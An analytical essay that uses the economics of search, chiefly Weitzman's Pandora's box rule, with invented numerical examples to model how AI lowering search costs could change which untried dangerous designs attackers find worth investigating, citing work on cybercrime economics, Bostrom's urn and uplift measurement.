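# How cheap AI-driven search changes which dangerous designs attackers can reach

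## Why some dangerous designs have gone untried

The economics of search studies how people decide what to investigate when each investigation takes time or money and may find nothing. Economists developed it to study shoppers, job seekers and research departments, but it applies equally to people looking for ways to do harm. There are many more possible ways to break into computer systems or build a weapon than anyone has the budget to investigate, so most go uninvestigated. Artificial intelligence (AI) is reducing the time and money each investigation takes, which could bring more of these methods within reach.

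A dangerous design may have gone untried because it cannot work, because nobody thought of it, or because somebody thought of it but judged its chance of success too small to justify the cost. AI most directly affects the last two cases. A system that proposes thousands of ideas will produce some that nobody had considered, and cheap expert labour makes it affordable to check long shots. If physics or biology rules a design out, AI only helps the searcher find that out sooner and for less money.

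A long period without some kind of attack could mean that the attack is impossible, or only that it has taken too much effort to find. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because people seldom publish the designs they decided against.

### A lost ring

Suppose a guest has lost a ring in a large hotel. Each room she might search is an *avenue*. For an attacker, an avenue is a distinct line of attack or design that someone could investigate, with an uncertain result. The *search cost*, c, includes everything it takes to find out whether the ring is in a given room: thinking of the room, searching it, and risking that the manager catches her there without permission. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that the room holds the ring, or that an avenue works if someone tries it once. The *payoff*, R, is what success is worth to her, in the same units as the cost. The *expected value* of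 the search is pR − c, her average gain per search if she could repeat it many times.

Suppose the ring is worth $100 and a room costs $5 to search. Her bedroom has a 30% chance of holding it, so searching there has an expected value of 0.30 × 100 − 5 = $25. A storeroom has a 2% chance, which gives 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −$3, so she leaves it alone. If the hotel lends her a machine that cuts the cost to $1 a room, the storeroom's expected value rises to $1 and she searches it, although nothing about the storeroom or the ring has changed. Searching a room with a 0.5% chance would still lose her 50 cents on average. The hotel may also have a cellar she has never heard of. A machine that lists every room lowers the cost of searching there too, because thinking of a place to look is part of the search cost. If several rooms are worth searching, she must also choose an order, a problem the economist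 Martin Weitzman solved with an exact rule.

The example is misleading in one respect, because there is only one ring and the search ends when she finds it. In reality, several methods of attack may work, and different attackers may find different ones. The example's numbers are invented. The reasoning about real dangers also uses invented numbers, along with published totals, because a list of promising untried designs would save attackers part of the search.

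Two more terms come from the study of AI risk. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task, or one like it, with an AI system than without it. In the hotel example, it is how much more often guests find their rings with the machine. A *threat model* is an explicit account of who might attack, what steps they would take, how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. A hotel worried about thieves would write down who might come for the ring, how they would get a key, how likely they are to pick the right room, and what the owner would lose.

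### Attacks that work and do not pay

Computer crime offers good evidence that people leave workable attacks untried because of cost. In the traditional threat model, an attacker, Mallory, tries every attack he has until one succeeds, so the defender, Alice, must block them all. The security researcher Cormac Herley argued in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that this model cannot hold for two billion Internet users, because there are far fewer than two billion attackers. Most users also ignore most precautions and are still not regularly harmed.

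In Herley's explanation, cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort". An attacker who wants money needs an average gain above the average cost. The average has to include failed attacks, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into cash. If attacks cost nothing, attackers would hit every target continuously, and the current amount of spam would be surprisingly low.

The need to pick out profitable targets deters attackers most when those targets are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. He then has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the profitable targets than among everyone else, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives reasons to think such signs are hard to find. Herley and Dinei Florêncio give a more everyday example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing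 the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to AI in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to use it. They note that a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. In an invented example where attackers make 10 cents per user, the popular program yields $1 million, which easily covers a $200,000 search. The obscure one yields $1,000 and might cost $20,000 to search, so criminals ignore it even though its defences are worse. If that search cost only $500, attacking the obscure program would be profitable too. Carlini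 and colleagues expected language models to have roughly this effect on little-used software.

This reasoning covers only attackers who want money. High costs are also only inferred from the absence of attacks, which a shortage of criminals could explain about as well. A cleaner test would be to fix a list of neglected avenues, cut the cost of searching them, and count the attacks found.

### Neglected problems in mathematics

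Mathematicians have run something close to that test on a harmless subject, the problems that Paul Erdős left unsolved. Thomas Bloom collects these in an online database. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, set an AI agent from Google DeepMind to work on the 700 problems still marked as open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature, and the solutions to the other four appeared to be new.

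Feng and colleagues thought these problems remained open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. In their view, nearly all of them could have been "easily dispatched by the right expert". An attempt had a fair chance of success, but the payoff was too small to draw experts away from other work.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that the ratio of 13 to 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions the agent located in earlier work as well as new ones, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

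By contrast, when people have left a problem unsolved because it is hard, AI can sometimes solve it, but seldom for $300. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. However, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on 1 August OpenAI released Astra's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with computer-checked certificates for all ten.

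If dangerous designs resemble this list, cheaper search will first find the ones people had neglected, then the difficult ones as budgets grow and systems improve. The resemblance is loose, because a mathematician does not risk arrest by trying an approach that is unlikely to work, and can check a proof without building anything.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), gives the best-known picture of dangerous discovery. It compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The picture leaves out how much money or effort each draw takes. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development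 continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first acquires much stronger policing and global governance. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

In the basic version of Bostrom's urn, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom recognised that this was too simple and suggested adding balls whose texture hints at their colour, strings that tie some balls to others, and many people drawing instead of one. The urn still doesn't account for how much effort or money each draw takes. Bostrom does grade inventions by ease, comparing a bomb that anyone could make in an afternoon with one that takes five people a year, but he is grading how easy an invention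 is to use once somebody has found it.

Bostrom credits luck for the fact that no one has yet invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If exploring a design costs money, another possible explanation is that people considered some dangerous designs and passed them over as poor bets. Cheaper search would then lead people back to those designs.

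*Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) starts from Bostrom's urn of inventions, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys civilization by default, and tries to quantify the catastrophic risk from human ingenuity. A forum post, *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applies Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record so far. After n draws without a black ball, the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 such draws, the chance of a black ball in the next 100 is about 9%. If AI doubles the pace to 200 draws in the same period, the chance rises to about 17%.

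So the formula still works if people draw balls faster, but not if they start drawing different balls, because it assumes that future draws come from the same mix as past ones. The first thousand were those that somebody thought worth paying for, while the next two hundred would include long shots that earlier searchers had turned down. Black balls might be more or less common among those long shots, and the first thousand draws do not show which.

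The people who search for dangerous designs also differ in their motives. Malicious actors want the harm itself or something they can gain by causing it. The most extreme are those Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Careless actors intend no harm, but they pursue dangerous lines of research even though others would suffer some of the harm from an accident.

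### Expanded threats and new threats

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) distinguished between existing threats that AI could expand and new threats it could introduce. AI could expand a threat by letting more people carry out a familiar attack, more often and against more targets, including some that had not previously been worth attacking. Their main example was the fraudulent message tailored to one victim, which then took skilled labour to write. AI could introduce new threats by making otherwise infeasible attacks feasible, such as those that depend on imitating a particular person's voice, which most people cannot do convincingly. It could also do so because AI systems have weaknesses of their own that attackers can exploit. The expansion of existing threats is well under way. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools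 that lower the skill an attack requires, according to a press release for the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, carried by the news agency AAP.

Easier search could let many more attackers reach dangerous designs that are already known, or it could lead one attacker to a design that nobody has tried. It may well do both at once, but the evidence that would reveal an expanded threat is of little use for detecting a new one.

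When AI expands an existing threat, investigators can measure the change against a baseline. They can count incidents before and after, or compare how people perform with and without AI, as uplift trials do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. If 4% of unaided people complete a task and 20% of assisted people do, the uplift is 5. Even with a baseline, readers have to check what an uplift figure measures, because organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of these differences. A RAND paper uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for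 changes between versions of a model.

For a new threat, the baseline success rate is zero, so the ratio of assisted to unassisted success is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable as an alarm, but it doesn't measure the size of the threat, because the ratio is infinite whether one assisted person in a thousand succeeds or nine in ten do. To estimate the size, an analyst needs to know what an attempt costs, what share of attempts work and how many people would make one. For an attack nobody has carried out, those figures have to come from neighbouring fields, such as software security, where people already search with AI and publish the totals.

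## The rule for which avenues are worth trying

An attacker with a list of possible avenues has to decide which to try, in what order, and when to stop. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this kind of problem exactly under some simplifying assumptions, whether the searcher is a job seeker or a research department.

He pictured the options as closed boxes and called the searcher Pandora. Each box holds a reward of unknown size, but Pandora knows how likely each possible size is. She pays a fixed cost to open a box. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found. She also has a *fallback*, a payoff she can take without searching further. She wants the highest average reward after subtracting what she spent opening boxes.

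She could in principle find the best plan by listing every possible sequence of results, but the list becomes unmanageable with more than a few boxes. Weitzman showed that she needs only one number for each box.

### The reservation price

Suppose Pandora has one closed box, which costs c to open, and can also have a sure payoff of z. If she opens the box, she pays c and then takes whichever is larger, the reward inside (V) or the sure payoff. So opening the box gains her V − z if V is larger than z, and nothing otherwise. When z is small, that gain is worth more than c on average, and she should open the box. When z is large, she should take the sure payoff. The box's *reservation price* is the value of z at which she is indifferent:

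c = the average of max(V − z, 0)

Under Weitzman's rule, Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best reward so far is larger than the reservation price of every box still closed. A box's reservation price depends only on its own cost and possible rewards, so she can calculate it without considering the other boxes.

Weitzman proved the rule by induction on the number of boxes. For a single box, it follows from the definition of the reservation price. He then assumed the rule holds for any m boxes and showed that, with m + 1 boxes, starting with the box that has the highest reservation price always gives a higher average payoff than starting with a box that has a lower one.

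Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) gave a shorter argument in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*. Suppose an investor pays the cost c of opening each box and in return receives any part of the reward above that box's reservation price. The reservation price is defined so that this excess averages c, which makes the deal fair. Pandora then searches for free but keeps at most the reservation price of the box she chooses. The best possible result for her is to get the largest of these capped rewards every time. Weitzman's rule achieves this, so no other plan can do better.

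### Avenues that either work or fail

An attack is often simpler than a box with many possible rewards. It works with probability p and pays R, or it fails and pays nothing. The average gain over a sure payoff z is then p(R − z). Setting this equal to c gives the reservation price:

z = R − c/p

c/p is the average cost of one success for someone who keeps trying avenues of this kind, because they need 1/p attempts on average. With no fallback, an avenue is worth trying if its reservation price is above zero, which means p must be greater than c/R, the *break-even probability*.

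Suppose success is worth $1,000,000 and trying an avenue costs $10,000. The break-even probability is 1%, so an attacker would ignore an avenue with a 0.5% chance of working. If the cost falls to $100, the break-even probability falls to 0.01%. The avenue with a 0.5% chance now has a reservation price of $980,000.

When cost falls a hundredfold, the avenues that become worth trying are those with a chance of success between 0.01% and 1%. The formula doesn't show how many there are. There might be thousands or none, so the number of avenues worth trying won't necessarily rise a hundredfold.

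### Attackers who already have a method

Many attackers already have a method that works. If that method is worth x to them, trying a new avenue gives them R if it succeeds and leaves them with x if it fails. Trying it is worthwhile if p(R − x) is greater than c, where p is the chance of success and c is the cost of trying, so the break-even probability is c/(R − x). If R is $1,000,000, an existing method worth $900,000 makes the break-even probability ten times as high as it would be without one, because success would gain the attacker only $100,000.

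| Cost of trying an avenue | Break-even probability with no fallback | Break-even probability with a $900,000 fallback |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| $100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

An attacker who is content with a known method therefore has little reason to explore. This may partly explain why criminals keep using old attacks. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes attackers who put off developing new exploits because of the fixed cost.

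Cheap search weakens this effect without removing it. At $100 an attempt, the attacker with the $900,000 fallback needs only a 0.1% chance of success to break even, while an attacker with no fallback who pays $10,000 an attempt needs a 1% chance. But AI could also improve the known method. If it raised the fallback to $990,000, the break-even probability at $100 an attempt would rise to 1%. So AI could make attackers more active without making them more willing to try unlikely avenues.

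An attacker with a fallback may have reason to try an avenue that, taken alone, is worth less than the fallback, so it is easy to underestimate how much they would explore. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a tutorial on rules of this kind, gives the example of a searcher who has a reward of 10 and can pay 1 to open a box with an even chance of holding 14 or nothing. Because she can fall back on the 10 if the box is empty, opening it is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 11, even though the box alone is worth only 0.5 × 14 − 1 = 6.

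This holds only if the fallback remains available after a failed attempt. If failure would get the attacker arrested, or lead defenders to block the old method too, the attacker stakes x as well as c. The break-even probability is then (c + x)/R, or just over 90% with a $900,000 fallback and a $100 search, and cheaper testing makes almost no difference.

### Why a long shot can come first

In Weitzman's example, an organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one new process. The alpha process costs 15 and takes one period to develop, and it saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20 and takes two periods to develop. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period.

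If the organisation can develop both processes, one after the other, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. Omega is the better first choice even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and has the higher average saving. If the organisation could develop only one process, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7.

The reason is easier to see if we ignore interest. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, calculate that the reservation prices without interest are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, and that the best plan is worth 78. If the organisation starts with alpha, it will want to develop omega whatever alpha yields, so it always pays for both and gains 75 on average. If it starts with omega, it has a one in five chance of finding the saving of 240 and avoiding the 15 for alpha, which adds 3 to the average gain.

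The order depends on the chance that a box ends the search. A poor result does little harm because Pandora can still open the other boxes, so the lower end of a box's possible rewards doesn't affect its reservation price. Weitzman concluded that options with a small chance of a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

However, the long shot comes first only because it has a larger payoff. If every avenue has the same payoff, the reservation price R − c/p depends only on p/c, and the attacker should start with the avenue that has the highest chance of success per dollar. If all costs then fall by the same proportion, more long shots become worth trying, but the attacker should still try them last.

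Time limits also count against long shots. If the organisation had time for only one process, it should choose alpha. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives an example with two boxes, one of which is available only in the first round. The other has a slightly higher reservation price because of a rare high payoff, so Weitzman's rule opens it first. It is usually empty, and by then the other box is no longer available, so the searcher gets nothing. The rule can do arbitrarily badly in cases like this. An attacker who expects defenders to fix a flaw soon similarly has good reason to use the dependable method first.

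### When the search stops

Cheaper search makes more avenues worth trying, but an attacker who needs only one success won't try them all. If each avenue either works or fails, the search ends at the first success, because that success is worth R. This is more than the avenue's reservation price of R − c/p, and no untried avenue has a higher reservation price.

Suppose an attacker knows of 20 avenues that each have a 5% chance of working and 5,000 that each have a 0.05% chance. Success is again worth $1,000,000, the avenues are independent, and there is no fallback. At $10,000 an attempt, only the first 20 are worth trying. The attacker has a 64% chance of finding one that works and gives up if they all fail.

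At $100 an attempt, all 5,020 avenues are worth trying. The attacker still starts with the 20 good ones and moves on to the 5,000 long shots only if all 20 fail, which happens 36% of the time. On average the attacker tries only about 660 long shots, but the chance of finding something that works rises from 64% to 97%.

An attacker who can already find a good method easily will therefore seldom reach the strange designs far down the list. Cheap search has more effect on attackers whose obvious options have all failed, perhaps because defenders have blocked them.

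### Unknown probabilities

Weitzman acknowledged that his result depends heavily on its assumptions, and wrote that "Pandora's Rule does not readily generalize". He listed cases that his model omits, including related boxes, parallel search, time limits, risk aversion, projects that can be abandoned halfway, rewards that can be collected during the search, and new opportunities that arise at random. Uncertain costs are easier to handle, because Pandora can use their averages if they are independent of everything else.

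People may not follow the rule even where it is correct. In *Pandora's rules in the laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris (2025) found that changing the search conditions strongly affected the order in which people opened boxes and how much they earned.

For untried attacks, the rule's most doubtful assumption is that the searcher knows the probabilities. Beyhaghi and Cai describe results showing that a searcher can do almost as well with a moderate number of past samples from each box, if the boxes are independent. But nobody has past samples of an untried design. An attacker can apply the rule by guessing p, though the guess may be far from the truth. Some workable avenues will then stay untried because attackers are too pessimistic about them.

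Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, studied a searcher who won't commit to any guess. She chooses the plan that minimises her worst possible regret, the difference between what she gets and what she would have got if she had known where the prizes were. With a single box, she opens it with probability (R − c)/R, where R is the prize and c is the cost of opening the box. That is 99% when R is $1,000,000 and c is $10,000, and 99.99% when c is $100. The success probability she guards against is c/R, the break-even probability.

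With many boxes, she worries most that there is only one prize and that she will look for it in the wrong places. If the boxes all cost nearly the same, nothing tells her where to start. In Auster and Che's model, she then begins searching n boxes with a probability close to

(R − c) / (R + (n − 1)c/2)

as long as R is greater than (n + 1)c/2. If R is smaller than that, the probability falls to zero.

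With 100 avenues at $10,000 each, she starts 66% of the time. If AI cuts the cost to $100 per avenue but also lengthens the list to 10,000 avenues, she starts 67% of the time, so the hundredfold fall in cost makes almost no difference. With 20,000 avenues at $100 each, she never starts, even though she fears there is a prize somewhere on the list.

Auster and Che developed the model to explain why shoppers sometimes buy less when they have more to choose from. It probably doesn't describe professional attackers well, because they usually have some idea of what is promising. Auster and Che also find that recommendations, or clear differences in cost, can get the searcher to resume searching. So for an attacker without expertise, a long list of ideas might be much less useful than a short list in a sensible order.

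### Related avenues

Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. The lost $100 ring shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two rooms has a 30% chance of holding the ring, and searching a room costs $32. The break-even probability is 32%, so neither room seems worth searching, and searching just one loses $2 on average.

But if the first room is empty, the chance that the ring is in the second rises to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, and searching there gains about $11 on average. A guest willing to search both rooms finds the ring 60% of the time and spends $54.40 on average, for an average gain of $5.60. Auster and Che prove more generally that when there is only one prize, Pandora should still open boxes in order of p/c, but she can't decide when to stop by looking at one box at a time.

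Avenues of attack that rely on the same idea may be more likely to succeed or fail together. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, give the example of a company testing ways to train a language model. If one combination of methods works badly, others that share a method with it will probably work badly too. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with a box that reveals a lot about the others, but he doubted that anyone could turn this into a simple rule except in elementary cases.

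Later work has mostly confirmed his doubts. Bansal and colleagues give an efficient method for a searcher who wants to minimise total cost and fixes the order of the boxes in advance. Its total cost is at most four times that of the best fixed-order plan. For a searcher who maximises reward minus cost, as Weitzman's Pandora does, they cite an earlier proof that no comparable guarantee is possible. Therefore, when avenues are related, c/R is only a rough guide to what an attacker will try, and each result can change which avenues are worth trying next.

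### More than one prize

Pandora keeps one reward, but an attacker may be able to use several. For example, someone who breaks into computers for money can profit from flaws in two different programs. If the payoffs add up and the avenues are independent, each avenue is worth trying whenever p is greater than c/R, regardless of the attacker's fallback or earlier successes.

In the example with 5,020 avenues, such an attacker would try all of them at $100 each and find 3.5 that work on average. The attacker who needed only one success tried about 660 of the long shots. So cheap search should lead to much more exploration where successes add up, as they often do in computer crime, than where one success is enough.

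Some attackers fall in between, wanting one big success but needing money in the meantime. Weitzman noted that when projects pay something while the search continues, it can be right to start with a cheap and safe one, even if the searcher is unlikely to choose it in the end.

### Searching in parallel

Pandora opens one box at a time and sees the result before choosing the next, but AI systems can test many ideas at once. Suppose an attacker has an unlimited supply of avenues that each cost $100 and have a 0.05% chance of paying $1,000,000. Trying them one at a time takes 2,000 attempts on average and leaves an average profit of $800,000, which is also the reservation price of each avenue. If the attacker has to launch all the attempts together, the most profitable number is about 3,200. These cost about $320,000 in total, and there is a one in five chance that every attempt fails, so the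 average profit falls to about $478,000. Searching in parallel is faster, but in this case it explores more avenues and earns less. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in extreme cases, where the prize is very rare and very large, searching all at once can lose almost all of the possible gain.

Parallel search can also make a pair of avenues worth trying when neither would be alone. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies searchers who open boxes in batches and pay a set-up cost for each batch. The work is motivated partly by people now sending many queries to a language model at once. In one example, the set-up costs 10 and each box costs 1 more. Box A has a 10% chance of holding 100, and box B always holds 9. Opening A alone loses 1 on average, and opening B alone loses 2. Opening them together costs 12 and gives an average best reward of 18.1, for an average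 gain of 6.1.

Two boxes that make a good pair can be far apart in Weitzman's order, so a searcher who groups neighbouring boxes may miss that pair. Dughmi and colleagues also show that without a set-up cost, opening boxes in batches is never more profitable than opening them one at a time.

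## Cheaper ideas, better guesses and the cost of testing

The examples so far have treated the search cost as a single number that AI cuts a hundredfold. In practice the cost has several parts, and AI may not affect them equally. AI can lower the cost of coming up with a candidate, meaning an avenue specific enough to test, and the cost of testing it. It can also improve the searcher's guesses about which candidates will work, so that fewer tests fail. An attacker may get one of these benefits without the others, and each has a different effect on what people try.

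### The part of the cost that stays

Suppose again that success is worth $1,000,000 and that trying an avenue costs $10,000: $9,000 for the idea and $1,000 for the test. If AI makes ideas a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to $90 + $1,000 = $1,090, and the break-even probability falls about ninefold, from 1% to 0.11%. If instead the idea costs $1,000 and the test $9,000, the same improvement lowers the total only to $9,010 and the break-even probability only to 0.9%.

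More generally, if AI makes a share s of the cost k times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

However large k becomes, this factor stays below 1/(1 − s), which is 10 when ideas make up 90% of the cost and 1.11 when they make up 10%. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a similar result by the economist Chad Jones for the whole economy. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of output, so automating all of it, even without limit, would raise output by only 50%, as the formula gives when s is one third.

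For an attacker, the cost also includes the risk of being caught. Suppose an idea and its test cost $4,500 each, and the risk is equivalent to another $1,000. If AI makes both the idea and the test a hundred times cheaper but leaves the risk unchanged, the total falls from $10,000 to $1,090. Even if ideas and tests were free, the break-even probability would fall only tenfold.

### Screening ideas before testing them

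Better guesses lower the whole cost of a success, including the parts that AI can't make cheaper. The average cost of one success is c/p, the cost of each attempt divided by the hit rate, so an attacker who raises the hit rate tenfold cuts that cost to a tenth.

If an idea costs $1,000, a test costs $9,000 and each idea has a 0.5% chance of working, one success costs $2,000,000 on average, twice what it is worth. Now suppose an AI system can screen the ideas at no extra cost, and it keeps one in 20, including half of those that would work. Out of 1,000 ideas, an average of five would work. The system keeps 50, including 2.5 of those five, so the hit rate rises to 5%. The attacker now pays for 20 ideas per test.

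| Average cost of one success | Ideas cost $1,000 | Ideas cost $10 |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | $2,000,000 | $1,802,000 |
| Screening | $580,000 | $184,000 |

Cheap ideas save only 10% without screening, which still gives the attacker no reason to start, but they save 68% with screening, because the attacker can discard most of them before testing. So even where testing is expensive, cheap ideas can matter a lot to someone who can choose well among them.

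A simulation that is often but not always right is also a kind of screening. It raises the share of real tests that succeed, but the attacker still has to run those tests.

### Prioritised search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) builds a model of research around this kind of ranking. In the model, a design is a choice of which elements to include from a list of N, so there are 2^N possible designs, or more than a billion with 30 elements. A predictive model, which can be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each design a probability of working.

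In the basic version, every design costs the same to test and pays the same if it works, so under Weitzman's rule the researcher tests the designs from most to least likely until one works or the next falls below the break-even probability. If the ranked probabilities are q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, the chance of finding a working design within z tests is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z)

A better predictive model raises the probabilities at the top of the list and lowers most of the others. If the researcher is now more likely to have succeeded by each point in the list, and is still willing to run the same number of tests, they are more likely to succeed overall and will run fewer tests on average.

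But a researcher with better predictions will also reconsider when to give up. The predictions may lengthen the list of designs worth testing by revealing more promising ones, or shorten it by ruling more out. Agrawal and colleagues show that when the list gets shorter, profit still rises, but the chance of a discovery can fall.

In an invented example, an attacker has 100 avenues that each seem to have a 2% chance of working. Success is worth $1,000,000 and a test costs $10,000, so the break-even probability is 1% and all 100 are worth trying. An attacker who stops at the first success has about an 87% chance of succeeding, runs 43 tests on average and makes an average profit of $434,000.

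An AI system then finds that ten of the avenues each have a 12% chance of working and the other 90 each have only about a 0.9% chance. The attacker tries the ten and gives up if all ten fail. The average number of tests falls to six and the average profit rises to $661,000, but the chance of success falls to 72%. If the cost of a test then fell to $100, the other 90 avenues would again be worth trying, and the chance of success would return to roughly its earlier level.

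Cheaper tests make attackers more willing to test designs that are unlikely to work, while better guesses about which designs will work can lead them to ignore most of the candidates. Running fewer tests also gives them fewer chances to get caught. If the AI system wrongly ranks a workable design near the bottom, people who trust its ranking become less likely to find that design.

### When testing is the bottleneck

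Agrawal and colleagues warn that researchers may not realise the gains from AI without a large investment in testing capacity. A laboratory that can run only 50 tests a year, with a 2% hit rate, will average one success a year. Another 10,000 ideas won't raise that average unless they lead the laboratory to choose a better 50 to test.

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, generating a specific design and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get overall productivity, so very low productivity at any stage holds down the total. The last two stages show why multiplying makes sense. If AI doubles the share of tests that succeed and robots double the number of tests each scientist can run, each scientist gets four times as many successes.

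This gives people who have either good predictions or plenty of testing capacity more reason to invest in the other. Agrawal and colleagues think the two kinds of investment could encourage each other, but that the process might not start without government help. In April 2023 the Canadian government made one of its largest research grants ever to "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out and the AI system learns from the result.

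The speed of a test matters as well as its price. Testing one design at a time is less wasteful than testing many in parallel, but it is practical only if each test is quick. Agrawal and colleagues find that faster tests are worth more to people who test one design at a time, so a field may settle into running either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. Better predictions might move a field from slow parallel tests to fast sequential ones, but only after costly reorganisation.

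Researchers can also use a test to improve later guesses, so an unlikely design may be worth testing in a part of the field with little data. However, scientists often don't publish their failures, and journals are more likely to accept successes, so predictive models are trained on less of the past work than they could be.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has said that a scientific problem suits AI when it has too many combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Agrawal and colleagues add that existing ways of predicting what will work should be poor. Software attacks come closer than physical weapons to having a clear measure of success and enough data, because a computer can often run the attack and check the result.

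### Measured hit rates

Plant breeders measured the effect of better-chosen candidates long before AI. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes two sugar-cane programmes that ran at the same research station in Barbados between 1929 and 1939. The older programme grew seedlings from random crosses and tested about 13,000 for each commercially successful variety. The newer one chose parent plants for particular traits and tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successful varieties and about 2,700 for each of the next nine.

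The newer programme's hit rate was five to seven times the older one's. Some of that difference may have come from starting afresh, since breeders had been working through the random crosses since 1880 and had probably found many of the best ones. The newer programme's hit rate also fell by a third between its first five successes and its next nine.

The Google DeepMind agent that recently worked on Erdős's problems had a hit rate of 6.5%. Of the 200 answers that human graders could judge, 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Counting every technically correct answer would raise the rate to 31.5%. People still had to examine every candidate that passed the agent's own checker.

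Hit rates from plant breeding or mathematics can't be applied to weapons. But both examples show that a hit rate means little unless you know how many candidates were tested, how they were chosen and what counted as a success.

### The best of many draws

Many designs vary in how well they work, rather than simply working or failing, just as some crop varieties yield a little more than others and some attacks do more damage. Someone who tests many designs can keep the best, so the value of extra tests depends on how much the best result improves as the number of tests grows.

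Evenson and Kislev calculate this for an exponential distribution, in which large outcomes become rare quickly. If outcomes start at zero, the expected best of n independent draws is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) × the mean

This sum grows very slowly. The best of 100 draws is about 5.2 times the mean and the best of 10,000 is about 9.8 times, so taking 100 times as many draws adds about 4.6 times the mean to the best draw.

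Outcomes may instead follow a Pareto distribution, which has a much fatter tail. With an exponent of 2, the chance of exceeding a given value falls by only a factor of four when that value doubles, however large it is. The expected best of n draws then grows with the square root of n, so 100 times as many draws make it about ten times larger.

| Number of draws | Expected best, exponential (mean 1) | Expected best, Pareto with exponent 2 (mean 1) |
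|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 886 |

On average, a searcher breaks the previous record equally often whether the draws follow an exponential or a Pareto distribution. After n independent draws, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution, so a hundredfold increase in draws produces about 4.6 new records on average. The average improvement per record is constant and equal to the mean for an exponential distribution, but grows in proportion to the previous record for a Pareto distribution.

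If the damage from untried attacks roughly follows an exponential distribution, a hundredfold increase in testing would make the worst attack found moderately more damaging. If it follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the worst attack found would be about ten times as damaging. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth, and it is hard to tell from a short record. The expected damage from the worst attack differs between the two by less than a factor of two after 100 attacks have been tested, and by a factor of nine after 10,000.

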